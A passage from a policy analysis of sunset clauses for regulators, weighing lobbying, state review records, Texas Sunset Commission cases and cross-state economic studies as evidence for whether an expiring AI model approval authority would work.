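The example also leaves out deals that involve other policies. A blocker might let the regulator stay at 6 in return for a tax cut or a new road. If a lapse would hurt almost everyone, the renewal may become a must-pass bill, one so damaging to reject that legislators attach unrelated demands to it. They have done this with agency renewals in Texas and with the fees that pay for drug reviews. The public is then harmed in some other area of policy, while the regulator itself may keep its powers.

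Finally, the example depends on Douglas's assumption that industry has not won over the legislature. If it has, a veto might still save a sound permanent law from repeal, but renewing an expiring one would require a majority that no longer exists.

### Lobbying without deadlines

Defenders of expiry dates reply that firms lobby over permanent laws too, and that legislators can raise money from firms without a deadline. Doernberg and McChesney describe "milker bills", which legislators introduce to attract money from the people the bills would harm, without meaning to pass them. When a major tax reform came close to defeat in the House in late 1985, one member asked a colleague why anyone would kill "the goose that laid the golden egg", and advised leaving the bill unresolved for a few more months.

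That reform attracted large political donations. The 56 members of the two main tax-writing committees raised $6.7 million from political action committees in 1985, up from $2.7 million in 1983, which was also a year without a congressional election. Congress often changed permanent tax law in other years too. One study covered 88 tax breaks, which Congress had modified 318 times by 1981, including 164 times since 1970.

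The tax scholar George Yin makes a similar argument against Kysar. He says that legislators can keep threatening to change permanent laws, and that if demand for new laws is almost unlimited, they need not hold back part of a favour to sell later. Kysar answers that expiry is still the stronger threat, and that each legislator has only a few groups willing to pay large sums. Her analysis of donations in 2008 partly supports the second point. The median senator received only five donations from political action committees that gave $5,000 or more. But on average these large donors provided only about 12 per cent of a senator's money from all political action committees, so senators did not rely mainly on a few large donors for that money.

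Permanent laws also allow rent extraction, so the dispute is over how much expiry adds. To settle it, researchers would need to compare donations around the renewal of expiring laws with donations around similar permanent laws. Lobbyists' stories show that some people profit from deadlines, but not that total payments are higher.

Gersen hopes that firms will be more honest if they must return to the legislature, a benefit this comparison would miss. Kysar calls such repeated dealing "a double-edged sword". Legislators who keep meeting the same firms may come to act for them, while members of the public, who each have little at stake, pay no attention. Gersen expects honesty to improve most where firms would otherwise deal with legislators only once. Large AI developers already have many reasons to return to the legislature, so an expiry date would probably add little to their honesty.

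A more practical defence is that a legislature may be unwilling to create a permanent regulator at all. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, studied bills in the Congress of 2007–08 to test whether an expiry date made a bill more likely to become law. Legislators may add a date when a bill is in trouble, which would bias a simple comparison, so Fagan and Bilgel used the number of children a legislator had as a source of variation in the use of expiry dates. They estimated an average effect of 60 per cent across all bills, and about 20 per cent for the bills that had a date. These estimates are reliable only if a legislator's number of children does not affect a bill's chances in some other way, which is a demanding assumption.

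If the finding is right, supporters of an AI approval authority may have to choose between a temporary one and none. An authority that legislators might weaken in five years could still be worth having until then. Kysar's position allows for accepting a temporary authority. She wants a general presumption against expiry dates, but a weaker one for emergencies and experiments, where she thinks the problems she describes are less likely.

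## The case that expiry is a formality and review does the work

Calabresi, the legal scholar who objected that expiry dates help opponents of regulation, also thought a law's age was a poor guide to whether it was obsolete. *Calabresian Sunset*, by Hutchinson and Morgan (1982), reviews his book of that year, *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes*. Calabresi agreed that legislatures leave obsolete laws in force, but he thought a fixed date would end some laws worth keeping and leave others unexamined long after they needed revision. He wanted judges to update old statutes instead.

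Legislators can avoid losing good laws by renewing almost everything, but then the threat of abolition means little. In 1980, while a federal sunset bill was before the Senate, the Christian Science Monitor's *Sunset law* called it "highly questionable" that Congress would let many programmes disappear. Marginal Revolution's *Against sunset laws* (2003), a short blog post, blames inertia for keeping laws on the books despite their expiry dates. A law with an expiry date lapses if legislators do nothing, so the complaint must be that they renew laws out of habit. On this view, any improvement in an agency comes from the evaluation before the vote, which a legislature could order without setting an expiry date.

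### What the reviews abolished

In 1981 Common Cause sent a questionnaire to the officials who ran sunset reviews in the 35 states that had passed sunset laws. By Stephens's count, those states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies since 1976 and terminated almost one in five. That rate overstates the threat to working agencies, because some of the agencies had already stopped working. In 1980 Mississippi scheduled 16 agencies for review and found that only one was functioning.

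Termination can also amount to a reorganization. After a 2002 review, Maryland abolished its State Board of Electrologists, which oversaw people who remove hair with an electric current. The board had money problems and a falling number of licensees. Baugus and Bose report that the state kept regulating the trade through a committee of its nursing board.

In figures that Baugus and Bose collected, Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware carried out 48 reviews between 2007 and 2014 without ending any board or law, though Texas ended 14 of 79 between 2006 and 2013.

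Legislatures sometimes changed the agencies they renewed, however. They modified about a third of the agencies in Stephens's count and renewed fewer than half with little or no change. The modified share rises to almost half without one state that had renewed very large numbers of agencies untouched.

People who regard expiry as a formality can accept these figures because they credit the evaluators for the changes. Officials who answered the questionnaire reported that legislatures adopted an average of 69 per cent of the evaluators' recommendations. Good evidence evidently helped, but pressure from professional associations was the main reason legislators voted against a recommendation.

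### Why states cut back

Stephens reports that each review took a median of 500 staff hours and cost nearly $12,000 on average. Half the states complained that reviews took too much time. Baugus and Bose estimate that completing a review and acting on it takes several hundred to several thousand hours.

Some legislatures had also scheduled more reviews than they could seriously consider. In 1977 the Alabama House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours, and it had to do so again the next year. Arkansas took up 136 agencies in 1979 and 89 in 1981, and complaints about the time this took nearly led to repeal.

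South Dakota suspended its sunset law in 1979, three years after Colorado had passed the first one. In 1981 North Carolina repealed automatic termination after its sunset commission had angered doctors and lawyers with recommendations about the boards that oversee them. Legislators there also complained about the commission's cost and took away its staff before it had finished its reports. Colorado's legislators rejected a repeal bill by two to one in the same year, but extended the review cycle from six years to ten and dropped the state auditor's long performance audits. Mississippi's law ended on 31 December 1984.

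Other states kept some form of review but dropped automatic expiry. The Council of State Governments records that in 1992 one state stopped its agencies from expiring every six years, so its legislature must now pass a bill to abolish an agency. Another state ended its sunset law in July 1992 but continued to audit and evaluate designated agencies.

Florida repealed its law in 2011. Common Cause had once held it up, with Texas, as a state where sunset reviews worked well.

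The number of states that still have sunset laws depends on what one counts. Baugus and Bose place 33 states in at least one of the four main categories of sunset review as of 2010. Florida's repeal reduces that to 32. In five of these, the legislature chooses which agencies or laws to review, and one of the five, Wyoming, is also listed as having repealed its law. Another six states had no general system but attached expiry dates to particular laws.

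The total is close to the 1982 figure of 35, though the two counts may use different definitions. States have more often softened their laws than abandoned them. Baugus and Bose suggest that states may have cut back because early reviews dealt with the most pressing problems and left less for later ones to find. If so, a state could sensibly end a sunset law that had worked. But they also cite a study that found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws.

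### Emergencies that the president renews alone

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 shows that an expiry date can matter little when renewal takes almost no effort. A president who declares a national emergency can use powers that Congress has placed in many other statutes. The declaration ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress, which does not have to vote.

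The oldest emergency still in force is 47 years old. President Jimmy Carter declared it on 14 November 1979, after Iran took American embassy staff hostage. Iran freed the hostages on the day Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, but Reagan renewed the emergency every year, and Little (2025) notes that every later president has done the same. The latest renewal, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), is dated 3 November. The stated reasons are that relations with Iran are not yet normal and that work under the 1981 agreements is still going on.

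That emergency is one of many. Around 40 were in force in January 2025, according to Little, and 48 later that year, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. In September 2026, President Donald Trump renewed for the 25th year in a row the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). According to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, 25 emergencies have lasted at least ten years.

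Emergencies occasionally expire, but not always because a president has decided the danger is over. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* includes a separate Iran emergency from 1995 that technically lapsed for two months in 2018. President Barack Obama had renewed it early, on 13 January 2017, and the next notice did not come until 12 March 2018. An emergency protecting Russian property connected with uranium from nuclear weapons expired in June 2013, a year after Obama had declared a new one protecting the same property.

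Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a resolution of both chambers, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that such resolutions were unconstitutional. Congress now needs a two-thirds majority to overcome a presidential veto, as Diamond (2026) explains in *One Emergency After Another*. Diamond also notes that Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025 and extended it a year later without further explanation.

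This is an extreme case because the person who holds the powers also decides whether to keep them. A state licensing board cannot renew itself, so its supporters have to get a bill through the legislature. The emergencies are therefore poor evidence that every expiry date is a formality, though they are good evidence about dates that the president can extend alone. If the president could extend an AI approval authority's powers by publishing a notice, the date would probably put little pressure on the authority.

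The Brennan Center has proposed a stricter deadline as the remedy. An emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and Congress would also have to approve each renewal. In effect, the Center blames easy renewal for the weakness of the present deadline, and still expects expiry to work if Congress has to vote.

### Review without automatic abolition

Those who think the benefits of sunset clauses come from the review would keep the review and drop the expiry date. Auditors would examine an agency on a regular schedule and publish their findings, and the agency would continue unless the legislature passed a law to change or abolish it. Opponents could then no longer weaken a sound agency by blocking its reauthorization bill.

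A state can start an audit programme without a sunset law. Tennessee began evaluating its programmes in 1973, before any state had passed a sunset law, and the office doing the evaluations later took on sunset reviews too. It allotted the most time to the agencies where it expected to find the most, with 6,000 hours for the mental health department and fewer than 50 for four agricultural boards.

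A sunset review in Florida also suggests that evidence can matter more than the threat of abolition. In 1979 *The Miami Herald* uncovered evidence that the state's medical board was failing to discipline irresponsible practitioners. The review confirmed serious problems, and legislators tightened the board's disciplinary procedures. Florida was unlikely to stop regulating doctors, so the findings probably did more than the expiry date to cause the change. The newspaper's reporting may have contributed as much as the review.

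*The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes a similar system for federal rules. Agencies estimate a major rule's costs and benefits before they adopt it, when they have to rely on assumptions about how it will work. They seldom check those estimates afterwards, when much better information is available. Manns would have independent reviewers test economically significant rules at regular intervals. He considers giving the job to the Government Accountability Office, the White House office that reviews regulations, the agencies themselves or a new agency, but concludes that each agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, may be best placed to do it.

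Suppose an agency expects a rule to cost firms $200 million a year and to produce benefits worth $300 million. Some years later the inspector general finds that the benefits are as predicted but the costs are $350 million. The agency would then have to withdraw the rule, modify it or justify it again with a new analysis. Manns calls this a "contingent" sunset because the consequences depend on what the reviewer finds. A rule that passed the test would not need renewal. He suggests piloting the system before extending it to the whole executive branch.

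The proposal reduces the opportunities for blocking, but an agency that wants to keep a bad rule could still produce another optimistic analysis. Inspectors general would also need a reliable measure of benefits, and almost half the states in Stephens's survey regarded the lack of good information on agencies' performance and value as a major problem. This problem would be severe for an authority that approved AI models, because its main benefit might be accidents that never happened, while the delayed releases and compliance bills it caused would be visible.

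Calabresi also objected to relying on review alone. Judge Henry Friendly had proposed a commission to recommend revisions to outdated laws. Calabresi replied that a commission that could only recommend changes would still depend on the legislature, whose inaction was the reason for wanting a commission. This objection is weaker against Manns's scheme, because an agency can revise its own rules without a new statute, but it is stronger when auditors find that the statute itself is faulty.

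A legislature can also stop ordering reviews. After South Dakota suspended its sunset law, it passed a law requiring legislative leaders to set up at least one committee each year to review state agencies. The legislature repealed that requirement in 2012.

### Why few abolitions do not prove the threat empty

Defenders of expiry dates reply that the threat of abolition can improve an agency even if no one carries it out. An agency that fears abolition may correct its faults before the review, leaving legislators no reason to abolish it. In Stephens's survey, officials in a third of the states said they had seen agencies "cleaning shop" before a review.

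The abolition rate alone cannot show who is right. Suppose a state reviews 100 agencies, 20 of which are bad enough to deserve abolition. If the threat is credible, 15 of the 20 might reform in time, and the legislature would abolish the other five. If the threat is empty, all 20 might stay as they are, and the legislature might abolish only the five that nobody would miss. The rate is 5 per cent in both cases, but in the first the expiry date led 15 agencies to reform.

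The survey gives the defenders only modest support. The officials who reported the improvements were responsible for the reviews, so they had an interest in believing the reviews had an effect. Officials in the other two-thirds of the states reported no such preparation. Agencies might also fix problems before any outside inspection, even one that could not end in abolition. Stephens attributes the reforms to the threat of termination, but adds that many of the agencies had never faced a serious review before.

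Doctors and lawyers lobbied hard against the process in North Carolina, which is some evidence that it was more than a formality there. But legislators ended automatic termination and removed the commission's staff at the same time, so the episode does not show whether the professions feared abolition or the commission's reports.

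## What Texas's reviews have changed

Texas has run sunset reviews since 1977, so its record is one of the longest tests of whether they change agencies. The Sunset Advisory Commission, which conducts the reviews, had 134 agencies and other entities on its 12-year schedule in September 2025. It credits the process with saving more than a billion dollars and making major improvements in nearly every area of state government, but most of the evidence for those claims comes from the commission itself.

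### From self-evaluation to closure

The Texas Sunset Act lets the legislature continue an agency for up to 12 years at a time, and the legislature usually grants the full 12. A review starts about two years before the expiry date. Agencies due to expire in 2027, for example, had to submit a self-evaluation before September 2025 that included performance data and described the problems they saw.

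The Sunset Commission has about 30 staff, who typically spend three to eight months on each agency. They may attend the agency's closed meetings and read its confidential files, including its lawyers' advice. They also invite comments from anyone with an interest in the agency. Comments that arrive before the staff publish their report stay confidential, even from the agency and the commission's own members. This protects employees and licence holders who complain about a regulator, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the staff's recommendations match what an industry asked for in private.

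After the staff report comes out, the commission holds a public hearing at which the agency responds and anyone may testify. The members vote about a month later. They can change or drop the staff's recommendations and add their own. Their decisions go into a bill to continue the agency. Both chambers must pass the bill, and the governor can veto it.

Ten of the commission's 12 members are legislators. The lieutenant governor, who presides over the Senate, appoints five senators and one member of the public, and the speaker of the House appoints five representatives and one member of the public. The two public members may not work for, lobby for, or own more than a tenth of a business that an agency under review regulates. The Act has no matching rule for the legislators.

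If no bill passes, the agency normally keeps its full powers during its wind-up year, and its rules expire when that year ends. A savings clause preserves penalties already incurred and proceedings already begun. If laws that the agency enforced are still in effect, the governor may assign them to another agency. An AI approval authority on these terms could go on deciding applications for a year after its expiry date. But Texas holds a regular legislative session only every other year, so the wind-up year would end before the next session began, and legislators could renew the authority during that year only in a special session.

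### What the reviewers look for

Reviewers always ask whether the state still needs the agency and whether the agency has met its goals. They also examine its handling of complaints, its powers to inspect and punish, its controls on conflicts of interest, and whether a less restrictive method would protect the public well enough.

The Act has extra requirements for regulatory agencies, which it defines as state bodies that can grant or refuse permission to engage in an activity. The commission must analyse such an agency's performance over at least the previous ten years and judge whether its targets measure the right things. The agency must, where practicable, notify every licence holder of the hearing and ask for their views. Other people can learn of the review from a notice on the agency's website. The firms and workers the agency regulates are therefore more likely to hear about the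 review than the people it protects.

Agencies that license occupations face a stricter test. Reviewers consider whether competition, private certification or other laws could do the same job, and how much the licence keeps newcomers out. For these reviews, the Act defines the public interest as protection from "a present and recognizable harm" and excludes "speculative threats". That definition may suit a board that licenses guard dog trainers, but if a legislature applied it to an AI approval authority, it would exclude much of the authority's purpose, which is to prevent accidents that have not yet happened.

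### What the totals measure

According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, Texas has conducted 603 reviews since 1977. It abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (about 7 per cent of reviews) and merged another 54 or transferred their work (about 9 per cent).

Many agencies have had several reviews, so the risk to any one of them over time is higher than 7 per cent. If each review carried that risk, an agency that went through four would have about a 25 per cent chance of being abolished. Important agencies face much less danger than minor ones. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Summary of Sunset Legislation 81st Legislature (2009)* lists 27 agencies and boards that came up for review in 2009, of which the legislature continued 20. The renewal bills for six of those 20 failed, including those for the Department of Transportation and the Department of Insurance,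 but legislators gave all six another two years. Abolition is therefore unlikely for an important agency, although Texas legislators have used renewal bills as leverage and once let the state's plumbing regulator expire by accident.

Abolitions have also become rare. The table compares the 2025 figures with earlier totals from *The Texas Sunset Review Process* (Mulverhill, 2017). That article appeared in a magazine published by the state comptroller, who had chaired the Sunset Commission.

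| Total to date | 2017 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies and programmes abolished | 38 | 42 | 4 |
| Agencies and programmes consolidated | 46 | 54 | 8 |
| Estimated savings and revenue gains | $980 million | $1.1 billion | about $120 million |

The savings are forecasts. The total stood at about $1 billion before the 2025 session, so it had hardly moved in eight years. The commission then added a net $135 million that it expected 13 reviews to save the state over the next five years. It credited $151 million to the prison department alone, so the changes at other agencies would have a net cost of about $16 million.

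Most of the prison figure, more than $147 million, comes from the legislature's requirement that the department write a plan for getting inmates into rehabilitation programmes sooner. The commission's staff estimated what the shorter waits would save. If the plan fails, the state will not save that money, but the commission has already counted it in its cumulative total, which starts in 1985.

The commission also reports a return of $17 for every dollar the state has spent on it since 1985, which implies spending of about $65 million. The $65 million excludes time spent by the agencies under review and by everyone who prepares comments or lobbies on the bills. The calculation also omits a regulator's value to the public, except where that value changes the state's budget.

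Since 2001 the legislature has enacted 80 per cent of the commission's statutory recommendations, and in 2025 it enacted 76 per cent of the commission's statutory and funding recommendations combined. Mulverhill compares the 80 per cent with a passage rate of about 20 per cent for bills in general. The two rates are not directly comparable, because an agency's renewal bill usually has to pass if the agency is to survive, while most bills can fail without consequences. Other recommendations can pass along with the renewal bill. The commission's members, as legislators, can also drop proposals they expect their colleagues to reject, and the adoption rate excludes staff recommendations that the members overrule.

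In 2015 specialists from other state legislatures reviewed the Sunset Advisory Commission's staff and methods and, by the commission's account, judged the Texas process a leader among the states. They assessed how well the commission conducts reviews, not whether agencies serve the public better afterwards.

### Licences removed

The clearest changes are to licensing. By the commission's count, its reviews eliminated 68 types of licence, registration and permit in the 2021 and 2023 sessions. More than 100,000 businesses and individuals had held them, in low-risk fields such as cemetery brokerage, real estate teaching and guard dog training. The reviews also ended eight health regulatory programmes that the commission considered low-risk.

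The 2018–19 review of the Texas Alcoholic Beverage Commission went further. The state still regulated alcohol under laws that had barely changed since 1935. The resulting bill cut licences and permits from 75 to 36, merged separate systems for beer and ale, and let small brewpubs sell beer to take away. This supports the argument that an expiring statute gives reformers a bill to amend. But Texas's sunset law was already more than 40 years old, so if the commission had been reviewed on the usual cycle, earlier reviews must have left most of the old system in place.

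Reviews sometimes also strengthen regulation. The Sunset Commission says the alcohol bill made the agency better able to regulate an influential industry. In 2017, bills renewing health licensing boards required practitioners to use a state database that tracks prescriptions, to curb drug abuse.

Legislators clearly use renewals to change what regulators can do, which suggests that renewal in Texas is more than a formality. It is harder to tell whether the public gained, because the commission counts the licences it removed but its published results do not include what happened afterwards to prices, complaints or injuries in those trades. People with a stake in a licence also follow reviews closely. When the staff proposed in 2014–15 to deregulate or transfer some health occupations, the commission received about 2,500 comments.

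### The Lottery Commission

In 2025 Texas abolished the Texas Lottery Commission but kept the lottery. Reviewers had found that the commission was often passive in planning and rulemaking and was struggling to adapt. They also noted public criticism of its stance on couriers, unregulated companies that buy tickets for customers. According to a bill analysis by the Texas Legislature, couriers accounted for an estimated 9 per cent of ticket sales for lottery draws.

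The Texas Tribune's *Texas Lottery Commission to be disbanded as state game gets new restrictions* (2025) reports that the Lottery Commission had allowed couriers for years but moved to ban them in the middle of the 2025 session. The commission may have been responding to the threat of abolition, to Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who had made a ban one of his top priorities, or to both.

The legislature passed neither of the two sunset bills for the Lottery Commission. Instead, the Senate made an exception to its rules for a separate bill, filed almost two months after the deadline, and passed it unanimously. The Texas Tribune's *Legislature clears the way for Texas Lottery to continue* (2025) reports that a House amendment to end the lottery failed by 71 votes to 58. The House then passed the bill by 110 to 29. The bill banned online ticket sales, abolished the commission and moved the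 lottery to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 3070*, the lottery will end on 1 September 2029 unless legislators continue it. The Senate had originally set the date in 2027.

Most of the Texas Lottery Commission's staff kept the same jobs in the same office, according to The Texas Tribune's *Spared from dissolution, Texas Lottery gets a second chance under new management* (2025). The main changes were new management for an $8 billion operation, tighter rules and another expiry date. The Sunset Commission's count of outright abolitions stayed at 42 while its count of transfers and consolidations rose from 53 to 54, so it apparently recorded the Lottery Commission as a transfer.

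The licensing department may not have been an ideal choice to take over the lottery. Four years before the legislature gave it that job, the Sunset Commission's 2020–21 review found that decades of taking in new or troubled programmes had stretched the department's ability to accept more without harming its service.

The Lottery Commission case shows that Texas will abolish a well-known agency. It is weaker evidence that the threat of abolition improves agencies before their reviews, because the commission knew when its review was coming and still performed badly enough to lose its independence. Legislators also risked less by abolishing the commission than they would have by letting the lottery itself lapse. If an AI approval authority's work could pass to another department in the same way, its managers might fear a review while its staff and the developers it regulated noticed little difference.

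### The Residential Construction Commission

Texas created the Residential Construction Commission in 2003 to register home builders and deal with complaints about defective houses. Builders had asked for the commission, and critics accused it of serving builders. *Capitol Offense*, an article by Mann in the Texas Observer, called it the agency that Bob Perry built. Perry was a Houston home builder and political donor. By law, four of the commission's nine members were builders or remodellers.

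A homeowner with a defective house had to go through the agency's inspection process before suing the builder. Even if an inspector confirmed the defect, the agency could not order the builder to repair it. Legislators gave the agency a first term of six years instead of 12 so they could assess it early. In 2007 they increased its powers and more than tripled its budget, to about $10.6 million.

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Texas Residential Construction Commission* (2009) includes the staff report published in August 2008. The staff found that registration did not test whether builders were competent or financially sound, and that a builder in trouble could stay in business by naming a different registered agent. About a third of the agency's 198 enforcement actions that year were for late registration. The agency took an average of 147 days to process an inspection request, and some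 cases had been open for 20 months.

Only 12 per cent of closed cases had produced a satisfactory offer of repair or compensation, though the share had risen to 36 per cent in the latest year. The staff based the 12 per cent figure on 740 reports sent in by the parties, so it may not represent every case. In a survey for the agency, about 69 per cent of homeowners said the process had not helped them resolve their dispute.

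The staff thought that proper regulation would benefit both homeowners and builders, and noted that 28 other states licensed builders. But they doubted that Texas had the commitment to set up such a system. They concluded that the existing system did more harm than good, and recommended abolishing the agency and repealing its statute. Because fees from builders and homeowners more than covered the agency's costs, the staff estimated that closing it would cost the state $700,000 in the first year and $300,000 in each of the next four.

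The agency objected that court cases were slow and expensive, and that many homeowners had signed contracts that kept them out of court. It said it had denied or withdrawn permission to operate for nearly 500 builders. In comments to the Sunset Commission, more than 200 people and groups, many of them homeowners, supported abolishing the agency. Fourteen opposed it, mostly builders and their associations.

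In December 2008 the Sunset Commission rejected its staff's advice and proposed to continue the agency for four years with stronger powers. Elliott (2008) reported in the San Antonio Express-News that the vote was unanimous and that the ten legislators on the commission had received at least $500,000 from builders since 2000. Perry had given $486,000 of it. The donations show that the legislators who review a regulator may depend on the same industry as the regulator does, though they do not prove that Perry bought the votes, since he gave widely to Texas politicians and some of the money dated from before the agency existed.

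The renewal bill would have introduced licences, longer warranties and a fund for homeowners who could not recover their losses. Builders' associations testified for it, while homeowners' groups and a trial lawyers' association testified against it, according to the House Research Organization's *Continuing the Texas Residential Construction Commission* (2009). Opponents objected that about 28,000 registered builders could get a licence without taking the new examination. The House passed the bill in May 2009, but it died in a Senate committee.

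Legislators let this agency lapse on purpose. Builder's *Texas Might Soon Be Looking for New Way to Resolve Defect Disputes* reported that the Senate had voted to close it. Senator Glenn Hegar, the vice chair of the Sunset Commission, had sponsored a separate bill to give agencies two more years if their renewals failed, but he was inclined to leave this one out. The agency's statute expired on 1 September 2009.

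The agency seems to have ended only because its statute had an expiry date. Three bills to abolish it had stalled in a House committee, and the full House had voted to keep it. If the statute had been permanent, the Senate could not have abolished the agency alone. This is good evidence that a deadline can remove a regulator that serves its industry, even when the industry wants to keep it and has the support of the review commission.

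However, the deadline did not produce a better regulator. A bill that might have created one failed, and the statutory warranties on new homes expired with the agency. Disputes returned to an older law that limited damages and gave builders a right to make repairs, according to Builder. The Star-Telegram later reported that anyone could set up as a home builder in Texas without a licence or any minimum training. Homeowners no longer had to complete the inspection process before suing, but nobody appears to have measured whether they got more repairs or compensation.

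The agency had also improved before it closed. In the second quarter of 2009, inspections took fewer than 100 days on average, down from 206 a year earlier. Fear of abolition may have helped, but the increase in authorized staff from 32 to 80 could alone explain the improvement.

### What an outside audit would need to measure

An auditor could start by checking the savings. The commission's claim about the prison department depends on inmates starting rehabilitation sooner, so the auditor would compare waiting times and spending before and after the change, then compare any difference with what the department had already planned to do. The Act lets the state auditor check whether agencies have followed the commission's recommendations that need no new law. That would show whether an agency had adopted a plan, but the auditor would also need to find out whether the plan worked.

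To judge the effect on the public, the auditor would have to follow trades after their licences ended. It could compare their prices, new businesses, complaints and injuries with those in similar trades that Texas still licenses. For home building, it could compare the share of serious defects that builders repaired, and what owners spent to get the repairs done, before and after 2009.

The auditor would also need to trace recommendations from the staff report onwards and record which ones the commission dropped. With access to the confidential comments, the auditor could measure how often the staff, the commission and the legislature did what the regulated firms had asked. A simple adoption rate would give a minor wording change the same weight as the abolition of an agency, so the auditor would need to grade recommendations by importance.

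Texas also reviews some bodies that cannot be abolished, which offers a way to separate the review from the threat of abolition. These bodies include 16 river authorities and some agencies that the state constitution created. In 2025 the Sunset Commission told four of the river authorities to improve their planning and contracting.

Suppose that agencies facing expiry cut their average time for resolving complaints from 200 days to 140 around a review, and that comparable bodies exempt from expiry cut theirs from 200 to 160. The review, or anything else that affected both groups, would account for 40 days of the improvement, and the threat of abolition for about 20. If both groups improved equally, the threat would have added nothing on that measure. River authorities manage water and do little that resembles licensing, so the auditor would need to find closer matches among the constitutional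 agencies. The auditor should also start measuring several years before each review, to catch improvements that agencies make in advance.

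## What comparisons between states show

Economists have compared states because nobody can observe how Texas's agencies would have developed without sunset reviews. Most studies favour sunset laws, and one reports that the laws raised economic output per person by more than a quarter. But the studies measured rules, budgets and output, which are poor indicators of whether a regulator protects the public.

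### Fewer rules

Sobel and Dove (2012), in *State Regulatory Review*, compared 14 procedures that states use to check regulations, such as legislative review, cost-benefit analysis and expiry dates. They counted a state as having a sunset provision if its new rules expire unless renewed, so their results are only indirect evidence about sunset clauses for agencies.

Sobel and Dove used six measures of how heavily a state regulates. Four covered all 50 states: Forbes magazine's ranking of regulatory climates, spending per person on inspection and regulation, the number of regulations that reached state supreme courts, and the number those courts overturned. The other two, counts of new rules in 2007, covered only 28 states. They then used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how each procedure relates to each measure while holding the other procedures constant.

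Expiry dates on rules were the only procedure with a statistically significant link to lighter regulation on all six measures. Other things being equal, states that had them placed about nine spots better in the Forbes ranking. The link remained when Sobel and Dove controlled for unemployment, income, education and the Democratic share of the vote. Their later journal version, *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, reaches the same conclusion.

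The link was weaker when the analysis used totals and controlled for population instead of using figures per person, and three of the six results remained significant. The choice of measure matters because a small state needs many of the same rules as a large one. Wyoming issued 194 rules and New York 681, but New York has more than 30 times as many people, so Wyoming looks far more heavily regulated per person.

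They found almost no link between periodic review without an expiry date and the level of regulation. The link was significant on one of the six measures when agencies reviewed their own rules, and on none when outsiders did. This counts against the view that sunset clauses work mainly through review and that expiry adds little.

The comparison is only a snapshot, so it is not reliable enough to make this finding important. The court figures come from 1995–98, while the information on procedures comes from a 2010 survey. Sobel and Dove rightly dismiss the possibility that heavy regulation leads states to adopt expiry dates, since that would have produced the opposite pattern. But a state whose politicians dislike regulation may write few rules and also put expiry dates on them, which would produce the pattern they found. They control for the Democratic vote in one election, but that removes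 only part of this problem.

The data are also limited. With the extra controls, the regressions on rule counts estimate 20 numbers from 28 states, so one or two unusual states could change the results. Shapiro and Borie-Holtz, whose 2011 study supplied those counts, found little evidence that review procedures affected how many rules states issued. The Forbes ranking includes each state's credit rating and transport infrastructure, which have little to do with regulation.

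It is also unclear how expiry would have reduced regulation. In Tennessee, new rules expire after a year, but Sobel and Dove cite earlier research showing that the legislature extended nearly all of them in the 1990s and let only one lapse between 2005 and 2010. Unless agencies held back rules they did not want to defend, the expiry dates can hardly explain a lower level of regulation.

### Lower spending

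Waller (2009), in *The Expenditure Effects of Sunset Laws in State Governments*, used data on state spending and employment to study laws that require regular review of agencies and programmes. Thirty states had such laws at the time, and Waller found that they spent less while providing more services. This conflicts with the study cited by Baugus and Bose that found no significant difference in spending.

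Waller attributes the savings to legislators' oversight of officials, not to the closure of obsolete agencies. States with comprehensive laws carry out the most reviews, and the effect was strongest there. The Council of State Governments defines a comprehensive law as one that requires every agency created by statute to be reviewed once per cycle.

If Waller is right, much of the benefit comes from regularly reviewing a whole state government, which a legislature would not be doing if it put an expiry date on one new AI regulator. The finding also does not separate the effect of the reviews from the effect of the threat of abolition.

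States also did not adopt these laws at random. Baugus, Bose and Jacob (2021) found in *Get in line* that hybrid legislatures, a type of part-time legislature, were more likely to use sunset laws to keep the executive in check. A state with such a legislature may also budget, hire and regulate differently for other reasons, and anyone simply comparing states would mistake those differences for effects of the sunset law.

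### How to compare states over time

Difference-in-differences compares the change in states that adopt a law with the change over the same period in states that do not. Suppose output per person rises from $40,000 to $46,000 in a state with a new sunset law, and from $38,000 to $42,000 in a state without one. The first state gained $6,000 and the second $4,000, so the estimated effect of the law is $2,000. The first state's higher starting point does not affect this estimate. But the estimate is right only if the two states would have gained the same amount without the law, an assumption economists call parallel trends.

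Synthetic control builds a better comparison by combining several states. The Tax Policy Center's *The Synthetic Control Method as a Tool* explains that researchers choose and weight these states so that the blend closely matches the adopting state before the policy began. The blend might be 50 per cent one state, 30 per cent another and 20 per cent a third. If the adopting state later reaches $46,200 per person and the blend $43,200, the estimated effect is $3,000 per person. Readers can see which states were used and judge whether they are sensible choices. However, the method cannot separate the law's effect from that of anything else that happened only in the adopting state at about the same time, such as the opening of a large factory.

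### The claim of large economic gains

In *An Iridescent Sunset*, Quandt and Jones (2026) used both methods on data from 1963 to 2021. The work is the public data deposit for their 2025 article in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*. They distinguished laws under which agencies expire, laws under which rules expire, and resets led by a governor. They note that earlier studies had found no improvement in efficiency and had shown only correlations.

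In the deposit, they use difference-in-differences to estimate that output per person rose by 59.8 per cent, or $14,000 in 2022 dollars. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt instead puts the rise at about 27 per cent, or roughly $9,000, within ten years of adoption. The Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work* presents the two percentages as the ends of a range for laws under which agencies expire. Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for state policies of this kind.

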